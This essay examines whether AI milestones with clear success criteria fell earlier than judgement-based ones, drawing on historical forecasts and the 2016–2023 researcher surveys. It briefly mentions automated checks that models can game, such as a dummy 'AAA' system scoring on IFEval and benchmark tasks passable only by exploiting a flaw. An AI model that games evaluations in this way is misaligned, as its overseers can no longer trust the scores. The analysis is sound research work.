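# Did clear success criteria predict which AI milestones fell first?

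## What a clear success criterion is, and when a milestone has fallen

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mark progress by milestones, which are named tasks at a stated standard of performance, such as beating the best human players of Go or writing a novel that reaches the *New York Times* bestseller list. Some tasks have results that nobody disputes. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a computer program passes or fails its tests. For other tasks, such as holding a conversation, writing an essay or choosing a direction for research, people have to judge the quality of the work, and their judgements differ. A common view is that AI masters games, mathematics and programming early because their outcomes are easy to check, and masters work that people have to judge later. Forecasters rely on this view to estimate how soon AI could do work that is hard to grade, above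 all alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

People who hold the view may be making any of three claims. The order claim is that AI mastered tasks with clearer success criteria earlier. The rate claim is that AI improves faster on such tasks, whatever its initial performance. The forecast-error claim is that forecasters erred in a different direction, or by a wider margin, on tasks with clear criteria than on tasks of judgement.

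An invented case shows how easily the rate claim can be true while the order claim is false. Suppose a system writes proofs at 10% of the expert standard and gains 15 points a year, while its essays stand at 70% and gain 6 points a year. The essays reach the expert standard after five years and the proofs after six. Suppose also that forecasters had allowed five years for the essays and twenty for the proofs. The forecast for the essays would be right, but the proofs would arrive fourteen years early, so theorem proving would be remembered as the great surprise of the period even though it came last. A chart of steeply rising mathematics scores therefore supports only the rate claim, though a reader can easily take it to show that mathematics came first.

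### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, supplied the usual words for the distinction in a November 2024 essay, where he placed tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. He was interested in supervision, and in a talk that July, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), he treated overseeing AI that is smarter than people as more or less the same problem as overseeing AI on hard tasks.

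Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have since restated this distinction in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They call a task crisp if "success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on correct answers", as in proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. On a fuzzy task, such as identifying objects in images or deciding what a research paper implies, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

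The images are an awkward case because they meet only one of the definition's two conditions, a criterion someone can state and agreement among experts. Nobody can write down what makes a pattern of pixels a bus, yet almost everyone who looks at the picture gives the same answer. Bowkis and colleagues therefore separate fuzzy tasks that people supervise easily, such as spotting a bus and, they think, writing, from those on which human judgement goes wrong systematically. Their example of the second kind is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed must carry light. Physicists widely accepted it on little evidence, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The Institute's researchers put a good deal of alignment research in the same class.

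Early success at image recognition supports the claim that milestones with clear success criteria fell first if the task had a clear criterion, and counts against it otherwise. If the definition of a clear criterion allowed either classification, no record could disprove the claim.

A clear success criterion is a rule that competent judges agree on and that settles whether an attempt succeeded. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to designing test tasks for AI, gives a rough test for whether a task has one. Two experts read the task description, and each writes a program to check solutions. If the description is complete, anything that passes one program also passes the other. A request to "make this game more fun" clearly fails this test. Picture labelling passes only after somebody has collected the labels, because both experts would then write a program that compares the machine's label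 with the answer key.

### A criterion is not yet a check

A success criterion can be clear even if applying it takes a lot of work. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, distinguishes the criterion from an automatic check. Let *X* be a set of problems, *Y* a set of candidate solutions, and *R* the set of pairs (*x*, *y*) in which *y* is a valid solution to *x*. *R* is the criterion. An automatic check is a program, Verify(*x*, *y*), that always halts and returns 1 if the pair belongs to *R* and 0 if it does not. *R* can be precisely defined even if nobody has such a program.

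When judges disagree, a program that returns one fixed verdict can't match them all. If 70% of competent readers call a story good and 30% call it bad, either verdict contradicts at least 30% of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the general result that no deterministic verifier is perfectly accurate if any irreducible disagreement remains among judges. Agreement doesn't make a task easy, either, because, as the same paper notes, a question can have one fully determined answer and still be intractable to compute.

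A check can also fail to measure the criterion it stands for. IFEval, a widely used test of whether language models follow instructions, uses programs that mainly check surface features such as length, letter frequency and keywords. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) tested a dummy system that answered every instruction with "AAA". The dummy scored 17.55, while GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, scores 19.72.

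### Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three

The best-known statement of why checks should matter comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His law is that the ease of training AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and he adds that AI will solve every task that is both "possible to solve and easy to verify". He breaks verifiability into five properties:

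1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by degree, where a bare pass or fail would not.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, offered a shorter list in November 2025 for judging how far an AI can practise a task. The environment must be resettable, so that the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Both lists describe what suits reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

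The lists are too compressed to test against history because they do not separate agreement on the criterion, the effort of applying it, the delay before a result exists, and the number of attempts anyone can make. Wei's first property is agreement, which has no counterpart in Karpathy's list. By Karpathy's list, any automated score makes a task rewardable, even one that gives credit for "AAA". Wei's "few seconds" covers both effort and delay, although his own examples show that the two can differ. Fact-checking an essay can begin as soon as it is written, but may take more hours than the writing did. A new diet takes one sentence to propose, but years must pass before anyone knows whether it works.

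It also matters how much work checking takes compared with solving. A Sudoku takes much less time to check than to solve, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models as checkers and found that they checked answers more accurately on tasks they were better at solving. For tasks that models solve poorly, a model's assessment of an answer is therefore a poor substitute for a proper check.

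Verifier's law is weaker evidence than it looks. Wei supports it by observing that most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. In the same passage he remarks that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore contains almost no hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The post *benchmarking real work*, on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that benchmarks tend to overstate what models can do because they leave out fuzzy work, which is expensive to grade. The law also sets no date, and its wording, "possible to solve", is compatible with any failure. It is closest to the rate claim, because it is about ease of training. It does not imply that a task without a check must be solved late if there is some other way to learn the task.

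### Seven cases

The table applies the four separate properties to some standard examples. The entries are rough orders of magnitude.

| Task | Do competent judges agree? | Cost of one check | Delay before the result | Attempts possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at chess | Yes | Almost nothing | Length of a game | Practically unlimited |
| Proving a theorem in prose | Nearly always, in the end | Days to months of specialists' reading | Weeks to years | As many as specialists will read |
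| Proving a theorem in Lean | Yes, given the formal statement | Computer time | Seconds to hours | Practically unlimited |
| Labelling pictures | Yes, for most pictures | A glance; almost nothing with an answer key | None | As many as there are labelled pictures |
| Open conversation | In part | Minutes of a person's attention | None for the impression, months for the advice | Millions, if the public takes part |
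| Folding laundry | Mostly | A glance | Minutes | Few per robot per day |
| Writing a bestseller | Yes | Almost nothing | A year or more | A handful |

Chess meets every criterion on both lists except Wei's graded reward, since a game has only three outcomes. Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many attempts gives a graded measure, which in chess is the share of games won.

The two rows for theorems describe one criterion. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A proof in ordinary prose has to meet the same standard of validity, and mathematicians nearly always agree on whether it does, but only after working through it. Once the proof is translated into Lean, people only have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind. If AI learned to prove theorems much faster after such translation,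 the explanation would be that checking had become easier, because the criterion was just as clear before.

Chatbots' conversation can be ranked by votes in place of a clear success criterion. *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?*, a blog essay, describes how the website Chatbot Arena does this by having people compare different chatbots' answers and pick the one they prefer. Counting votes measures the disagreement among judges but does not remove it, so conversation stays well towards the fuzzy end even with millions of votes.

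Anyone can see whether a shirt is folded, but it is harder to write down a check that specifies how flat the shirt must lie and whether a turned-in sleeve is acceptable. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) compared the programmed success criteria in RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark, with the robot's instructions. It found 20 tasks on which the two disagree, most often because the program applied an arbitrary threshold or a rule that the instruction left out. In LIBERO, another robotics benchmark, one instruction is to put a bowl on top of the front bowl, but the program counts the task as done only if it is on the back one. Laundry does even worse on Karpathy's conditions, because each attempt takes minutes of a real robot's time and someone has to crumple the shirt again before the next attempt.

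The bestseller is the most awkward case for the common view. A book is either on the newspaper's list or not, but the result arrives long after the writing, publishers will try few such books, and buyers respond to advertising and the author's name as well as to the prose. Whether the novel is any good is a separate question, and readers want conflicting things from a novel. Leike's line puts a bestseller near chess, while Karpathy's conditions put it about as far from chess as a task can be. A forecaster who expects tasks with clear criteria to fall first has to choose between the two.

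Tasks can also become easier to check. Wei points out that people can prepare an answer key for competition mathematics or a good set of test cases for a programming problem. Leike, in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that several areas of alignment research, a fuzzy field overall, now have usable measures of progress. He suggests that in other areas researchers could write a grading rubric and refine it until models can no longer easily game it. Researchers tend to build checks for the tasks they are working on, which is partly why the milestones that have fallen look easy to check today. A fair comparison therefore rates each task by how checkable it was when the forecast was made.

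### What counts as fallen

Dating a milestone is as hard as classifying it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in one game in February 1996 but lost the match, then won the rematch in May 1997. Chess fell in 1996 if the criterion is a first demonstration, or in 1997 if it is parity with the best human. A machine that could reliably beat any champion came later.

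A system can succeed in a demonstration long before it is reliable. A robot that folds a shirt correctly nine times in ten makes an impressive video, but it will fold ten shirts without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

Surveys of AI researchers have used another standard, feasibility. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked 352 researchers when 32 milestones would become "feasible". Its chart of selected milestones uses the performance of human experts or professionals as the standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that put similar questions to 2,778 researchers. It defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to try. For machines that outdo people at every task, both surveys also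 required that the machines do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers".

If a milestone falls when the task becomes feasible, its date doesn't depend on whether anyone bothers to do the task, but nobody can observe that date directly. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it isn't, so two well-informed people can disagree for years about whether a milestone has already fallen. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 list in their 2023 survey, including any that they might themselves have judged done. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the researchers changed the wording to "achieved and made public" so that they could score the answers objectively. This wording introduces a different distortion, because a laboratory that wins at a famous game has every reason to announce it, while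 an AI that drafts a good research agenda may do so inside a company that never announces it. Using public achievement is therefore likely to date clearly defined milestones promptly and fuzzy ones late, which biases the record in favour of the order claim.

AI systems can fail a benchmark task for reasons other than lack of ability, even when the task is checked automatically. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 automatically checked tasks, from a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, that no AI system had legitimately passed. After review, 78 remained as credible unsolved problems. Of the other 47, 14 had a broken reference solution (the task's own worked answer), 8 had faulty testing infrastructure, 4 could be passed only by exploiting a flaw, and 21 had not been shown to be solvable. So more than a third of the apparent failures were poor evidence of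 what AI could not do.

### What would count for and against each claim

A fair test of the claim that milestones with clearer success criteria fell earlier would apply one definition of "fallen" to all of them and compare tasks of similar difficulty, such as those performed to a professional standard. The Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, have criteria as clear as any in chess, but if one fell late, that would mostly reflect its difficulty. The evidence supports the claim if, among comparable tasks, the ones with clearer criteria fell earlier. Evidence against it would be machines that could hold a conversation at a high standard while they still could not fold a shirt, because success at folding a shirt is easier to define.

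Testing the rate claim requires a trend on a common scale, not scores from a single date. One such scale is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. If the time horizon doubles faster on work that programs check than on work that people grade, the rate claim is right. Equal doubling times would count against it, even if the time horizon were always much longer on the work that programs check.

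Forecast error is the year a milestone fell minus the year by which forecasters gave it a 50% chance of falling, so a negative error means the milestone fell earlier than forecast. The forecast-error claim holds if these errors differ in sign or size between tasks with clear criteria and tasks with fuzzy ones, and fails if they are about the same for both.

Unresolved milestones make the comparison difficult. *Forecasting AI Progress* counted two milestones from the 2016 survey as achieved by the start of 2022, Atari video games and poker, and both have a score. The designers of the 2019 survey deliberately looked for clear resolution criteria for the four milestones they added. If judges cannot agree on whether a fuzzy milestone has been reached, it never gets a date. A scorer who drops it from the list has only the forecasting errors on tasks with clear criteria, and nothing to compare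 them to.

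## What forecasters before 2016 expected to come first

Forecasters before 2016 seldom ranked milestones. Most gave a date for one achievement, or a single date for several, so readers have to infer the expected order from the dates and the reasons behind them. The reasons matter because, of those who expected chess to fall early, only the ones who reasoned that a game has an exact result were claiming that tasks with clear success criteria fall first. Some forecasters reasoned from how well people can specify a task, and some from how hard people find it. Others believed that one general ability underlies all intellectual work, which would make the milestones fall close together.

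### Turing's fifty years

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing forecast that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would pick correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. The quality of a conversation is a matter of judgement, but the game, like the bestseller, sets a clear criterion for it, because anyone can count the wrong guesses.

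Turing seems to have based his date on the size of the program. He estimated that the machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage, and he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working for fifty years would produce roughly 1.1 billion (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50), provided that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He preferred the quicker method of programming something like a child's mind and teaching it. He argued that rewards and punishments could only be part of the teaching, because their number limits how much a pupil can learn from them alone, and he wanted to instruct the machine in language as well. His argument is an early reason to doubt that an exact score makes a task easy to learn, because even a long game of chess yields only one result.

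Turing did not predict whether games or conversation would come first. He wrote that many people thought it best to start with something very abstract, such as chess, but that one could also give the machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child. He did not know which approach was right and thought both should be tried.

One of Turing's sample exchanges shows why a conversation test might be harder than it looks. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the respondent pauses for half a minute and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. The error is presumably deliberate, since a machine that added instantly and perfectly would give itself away.

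*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reports a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, for the human 73% of the time. Turing's standard was only 30%, so the milestone was reached by 2025 and his forecast was at most about twenty-five years too early.

### Four predictions with one deadline

The most quoted forecast in the field comes from *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), a lecture that Herbert Simon gave in Pittsburgh in November 1957. He and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also expected that by then a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology,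 they predicted, would take the form of computer programs or of statements about such programs.

All four predictions have the same deadline, so they imply no order between chess, which has an exact result, and music, which critics have to judge. They also don't place either one before conversation. When a philosopher writing about the Turing test asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction, Simon replied that the predictions had nothing to do with that test. In the same exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

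The lecture did contain a different kind of order, from well-structured problems to ill-structured ones. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts in which Simon and Newell explain the difference. A well-structured problem can be stated explicitly in numbers and solved with a known, feasible method. A problem is ill-structured if its variables are words, as in drafting a sick-leave policy; if its goal is vague, as in judging a school system; or if nobody has a workable method. Computers had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems, and Simon and Newell thought ill-structured ones were about to follow.

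This resembles the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, but it divides the milestones differently. Only the vague goal means that a success criterion is missing. Chess has a clear criterion, yet it was ill-structured in 1957 because no computer could search through all the possible games. Simon and Newell expected progress on both chess and music from heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to narrow a search. They already had a program that found proofs of theorems, and they knew of one that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A and of a computer that composed in the manner of Palestrina. They remarked that a simple algorithm could check a proof and that finding one was the creative part, but they did not infer that theorem proving would come before music.

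Chess took thirty years longer than Simon and Newell had predicted, until Deep Blue won its match in 1997. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997), a mailing-list post from that October, points out that the match was not for the official title. Simon and Newell had also predicted that a program would discover and prove a theorem. The closest case Sullivan could think of was the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s that a program at Argonne National Laboratory settled in 1996. The program proved the theorem but had not discovered it, so it met half of the prediction, twenty-nine years late.

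Sullivan had no candidate for the music prediction and asked the other subscribers for one. Some later writers count the pieces that David Cope's composing programs produced, but nobody has established a year in which critics generally accepted them. Sullivan also found the psychology prediction hard to assess. Computer models had become influential by 1997, but they were still well short of "most theories", and the deadline had been 1967. So only the two predictions with the clearer tests have dates, and those dates are open to some argument over wording.

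### Routine work first

Some writers expected well-specified work to come first. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, examines the original texts of many early predictions. One is a 1960 paper by the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who foresaw a partnership in which people would "set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria, and perform the evaluations" and machines would do the work that could be made routine. Licklider thought this stage might last ten years or five hundred, a range so wide that it could hardly be wrong. His reasoning is the closest of any here to the modern view, because it leaves people with exactly the parts of research that have no criterion yet.

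Simon also implied an order in 1960, in a passage that people usually quote without its context. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But Muehlhauser shows that Simon went on to list the jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage: manual work in rough surroundings, some problem solving that nobody had reduced to a program, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Comparative advantage concerns relative productivity, so the list shows where Simon expected the machines' lead to be smallest, even if they could do everything. Chess fell decades before machines could pass for people in typed conversation, which fits his ranking as far as typing can stand in for meeting face to face. The roboticist Hans Moravec later popularized a similar point about physical work.

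### If chess needs a whole mind

Many of the first AI researchers cared about chess for a different reason. According to a 1983 account that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that understanding the essence of great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellect. On this view, AI would master chess early only because chess was a convenient place to study a general ability, and success at chess would soon carry over to everything else.

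Douglas Hofstadter started from a similar premise in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and reached the opposite conclusion about chess. In a passage quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that there would be no chess programs that could beat anyone, because any program that good would have general intelligence and might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Conversation would then arrive no later than champion chess. Hofstadter is the only forecaster here who clearly rejected the order of games first and conversation afterwards. He also expected programs to write beautiful music, but not soon, because he thought they would first need emotions as complex as ours.

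Deep Blue's victory proved Hofstadter's 1979 prediction about chess wrong eighteen years later. Deep Blue did nothing but play chess, and so did the stronger programs that followed it. Davis recalls finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, though he allows that hindsight may be deceiving him. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter as later saying that Deep Blue's good chess tells us nothing about how people play.

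His mistake was reasonable at the time. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* observes that the only known chess players had been people, who are also good at many other things, so nobody could see how little of that ability chess requires until a program played well without it. We should not assume that early forecasters saw chess as we do now, as a narrow task with a convenient score, because the later success of chess programs did much to create that view.

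The statistician I.J. Good also believed in a single general ability, but reasoned from evolution. In 1962, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good argued that the main difficulty was matching a small lizard's latent intelligence, even though no lizard can play draughts. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a baby, only a million of them in human form, so the steps from lizard to baby and from baby to Newton should be comparatively easy. He guessed that the resulting explosion in science would come in 1978, and by 1970 had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. His argument places draughts after the lizard because people learned such games last, regardless of whether anyone can check the result.

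Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, expected computers to succeed at games well before conversation. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he gave 2029 as the date for passing the Turing test. He argued from trends, chiefly the rising ratings of chess programs and the growth of computing power towards his estimate of what a brain uses. The chess forecast was a year too cautious. The conversation forecast is harder to score because in 2002 he bet $20,000 on it under much stricter rules than Turing's, with two-hour interviews, so a result from a five-minute test does not settle the bet.

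### What 21 specialists expected in 2009

One advantage of an expert survey is that everyone answers the same questions. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and 17 of the 21 said they were doing AI research. The questions covered four milestones: passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence.

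*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the dates for a 50% chance of success as 2030 for the third-grade test, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. A person might also achieve them in that order, but the gaps between the dates are small compared with the respondents' uncertainty. For the Turing test alone, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists median dates of 2020 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

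The respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but they agreed on little else about the order. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a popular summary by the same team, gives their reasons. One expert thought Nobel-quality work easier than the Turing test because a machine taking the test must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities", as the machine in Turing's example does by adding slowly and getting the sum wrong. Another said that the machine would need everything a scientist needs and would also have to fake irrationality and emotion. The survey team found the disagreement surprising. As AI Impacts notes, the team had pointed out that human development suggests great science comes long after ordinary conversation.

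None of the reported reasons concerns how easily success could be checked. The closest is one expert's comment that advances in language processing might pass a third-grade exam without producing anything as intelligent as a third-grader. The expert was right that an exam can be easier than the ability it is supposed to measure. By 2023 GPT-4, another OpenAI model, was doing very well on a biology exam for American high-school students, which Second Thoughts attributes to shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge.

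The median forecasts for school-level problems and the Turing test were too late, though the size of the error on the Turing test depends on the version used. AI Impacts reports that the organisers steered respondents who asked towards an hour-long conversation rather than a five-minute one, because chatbots might game the shorter test. There is no agreed date for Nobel-quality science by AI, because a judge has to decide how much credit the machine deserves. The 2024 chemistry prize, for example, recognised AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but went to the people who built it.

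Other polls of the period don't show which milestones forecasters expected first, because they were about human-level intelligence as a whole. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 computer scientists from the early 1970s and another from a 2006 conference. In their own poll, 170 respondents estimated when machines could carry out most human professions. The 2016 survey of researchers allows far more comparison because it covered 32 separate milestones.

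### The size of the errors, and which predictions people remember

The table scores the dated forecasts, with a plus sign for milestones reached later than forecast. Turing, Simon, Newell and Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so their dates count here as even-chance estimates.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Forecast date | Standard for scoring | Fell | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | 1950 | About 2000 | 30% wrong guesses after five minutes | By 2025 | At most +25 |
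| Chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Match win over the reigning champion | 1997 | +30 |
| New theorem | 1957 | 1967 | Proof of a problem that people had posed | 1996 | +29 |
| Admired music | 1957 | 1967 | Acceptance by critics | No agreed date | None |
| Chess champion | 1990 | 1998 | Match win over the reigning champion | 1997 | −1 |
| Third-grade problems | 2009 | 2030 | School exam | By 2023 | −7 or earlier |
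| Turing test | 2009 | 2040 | Turing's five-minute version | By 2025 | −15 or earlier |
| Nobel-quality science | 2009 | 2045 | Judgement of scientists | No agreed date | None |

The errors give little support to the forecast-error claim. Forecasts from the 1950s were too early by about 25 years or more for chess and theorems, and Turing's forecast for conversation was too early by perhaps nearly as much. The 2009 specialists' forecast for conversation was too late. In this small set, whether a forecast was too early or too late was more closely related to the year it was made than to how clear the criterion was.

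The set is also biased, because people repeat predictions that failed strikingly. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, for example, is a list whose compiler openly chose predictions that failed. Even a broader collection can draw on a narrow range of sources. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one came from early AI scientists, a close group of futurists, and people questioned by a single interviewer. Doubters left fewer dates to score. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who laughed when he heard the ten-year forecast, a reaction that implies no particular year.

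Some famous failed predictions may not be genuine. In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had promised a machine within three to eight years that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser finds good reason to distrust the article, which misnames Alan Turing as "Ronald".

Collecting failed predictions exaggerates the typical error, but it would distort the expected order only if people remembered some kinds of task more than others. They do seem to remember chess more than music. The 1957 entry in *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* quotes the chess forecast and omits the music one, and Simon's correspondent also asked about chess in 1998. Unlike a prediction about aesthetic value, which people can keep disputing, a prediction about chess can fail on a known date. Retellings therefore make it look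 as if the pioneers expected games first, although Simon and Newell gave chess and music the same ten years. A survey avoids this selection by fixing its questions in advance, but the 2009 survey questioned only 21 people, and none of its four milestones was a game.

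## The researcher surveys of 2016 to 2023, graded

The best test of the order claim comes from the 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and four colleagues. It fixed 32 milestones in advance, including seven games and three physical tasks, and enough have been reached to compare the actual order with the expected one. Grace's group asked researchers nearly the same questions again in 2022 and 2023, and two other writers have graded the answers.

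### What the 2016 survey asked

Grace's group wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them replied in May and June 2016. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording of the questions. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person answered for four tasks drawn at random, so some of the medians in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* are based on fewer than 30 answers.

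The two forms of the question measure the same beliefs, but people answered them differently. Respondents to the first form gave AI a 50% chance of composing a song good enough to reach the US Top 40 within ten years, while respondents to the second gave it 27.5%. A difference of a year or two between tasks therefore means little. The medians quoted here all come from the first form.

The longest median forecast was 50 years, for an AI that could "routinely and autonomously" come up with and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. The second longest was 35 years, for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Writing a bestselling novel came third, at 30 years. The researchers evidently did not think a clear criterion, such as the validity of a proof, makes a task easy.

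The surveyed researchers gave eight tasks, all with easily defined success, at least an even chance of being feasible within five and a half years: winning at poker, beating the best players of the video games Angry Birds and StarCraft II, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, answering simple factual questions, and folding laundry. No task that depends mainly on someone's judgement of quality, such as writing a history essay or translating, had an even chance that early.

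### Ten of 32 by February 2023

Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, graded these forecasts in February 2023. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so Levermore treated a task as feasible by early 2022, five and a half years after the survey, if an AI had publicly done it by early 2023. He counted 10 of the 32 tasks as met and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. The forecasts implied that about 9 would be met.

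To measure accuracy he used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of tasks, pᵢ is the probability that forecasters gave to task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the task fell and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. That left 24 tasks at 10%, of which six fell; seven at 50%; and poker at 90%, which also fell. The score is then

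(6 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.1²) / 32 ≈ 0.21.

The researchers had the overall pace about right. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had predicted waits 1.5 times longer, and 0.29 if they had predicted waits 1.5 times shorter.

The researchers knew a little about the order in which tasks would fall, but much less than they knew about the pace. Levermore tested their ordering by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks. This gave a worse score of 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest. But he made only one shuffle, and it scored worse than the average over every possible shuffle, which is about 0.27. A forecaster who gave every task a 28% chance, the researchers' own average, would have scored 0.22. Rounding made the researchers' score somewhat worse, and finer estimates of their probabilities bring it down to roughly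 0.20.

### One game in seven

Levermore concludes that AI had moved faster than forecast in generating text and code, and slower in playing games and in robotics. Three groups of tasks from his table show how much this differs from the common view.

| Group | Tasks | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 7 | 1 (poker) |
| Physical tasks | 3 | 0 |
| Answering questions, writing an essay, explaining moves in a game | 5 | 4 (all but the essay) |

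Games are the standard example of a task with a clear success criterion. The criteria for the physical tasks are nearly as clear. For example, timing a five-kilometre race shows whether a two-legged robot has outrun the fastest people. Only one of the five language tasks has a criterion of that kind, and it requires simple facts, such as the poisonous substance in oleander plants. The others require good answers to questions like "How safe is seeing a chiropractor?", or an explanation that feels complete to a layman.

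When AI had mastered four of the five language tasks (the essays and explanations), it had still not mastered nine of the ten games and physical tasks, even though those had clearer success criteria. One such exception could be a task that happened to be unusually hard, but nine are too many for the claim that clarity alone determines the order.

The opposite rule, that tasks with unclear criteria fall first, predicts no better. Writing simple programs and sorting long lists both have clear criteria, and Levermore counts both milestones as met.

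### The repeats of 2022 and 2023

Grace's group asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022 and received 738 replies. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the surveys keep almost identical wording from year to year so that changes in opinion show up. For the same reason, the group did not remove tasks that AI had already done.

Scott Alexander graded both sets of forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He thought the 2016 panel was astonishingly good. Six milestones had come earlier than its median forecasts and six later, and it had predicted the exact year of the high-school essay milestone. The 2022 panel did far worse. Nine milestones had fallen by the time he wrote, all earlier than the panel expected, and it had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of falling so early. One of the nine was in poker, where a program called Pluribus had beaten champion players in 2019, yet the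 2022 panel didn't expect a machine good enough for the World Series of Poker until 2027.

Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about tasks already done. Alexander answers this with five milestones that OpenAI's ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. That assumption can't explain the panel's forecasts for these milestones, which ranged from four to ten years.

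Alexander also compared the order in which the 2022 panel expected tasks to fall with the order in which they fell. The correlation was weak, between 0.1 and 0.2 depending on the method, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. The panel expected Angry Birds to fall soonest, but it had not fallen. Most of the 32 tasks had not fallen either, so the correlation depends on how the calculation treats the missing dates, which is probably why Alexander gives a range.

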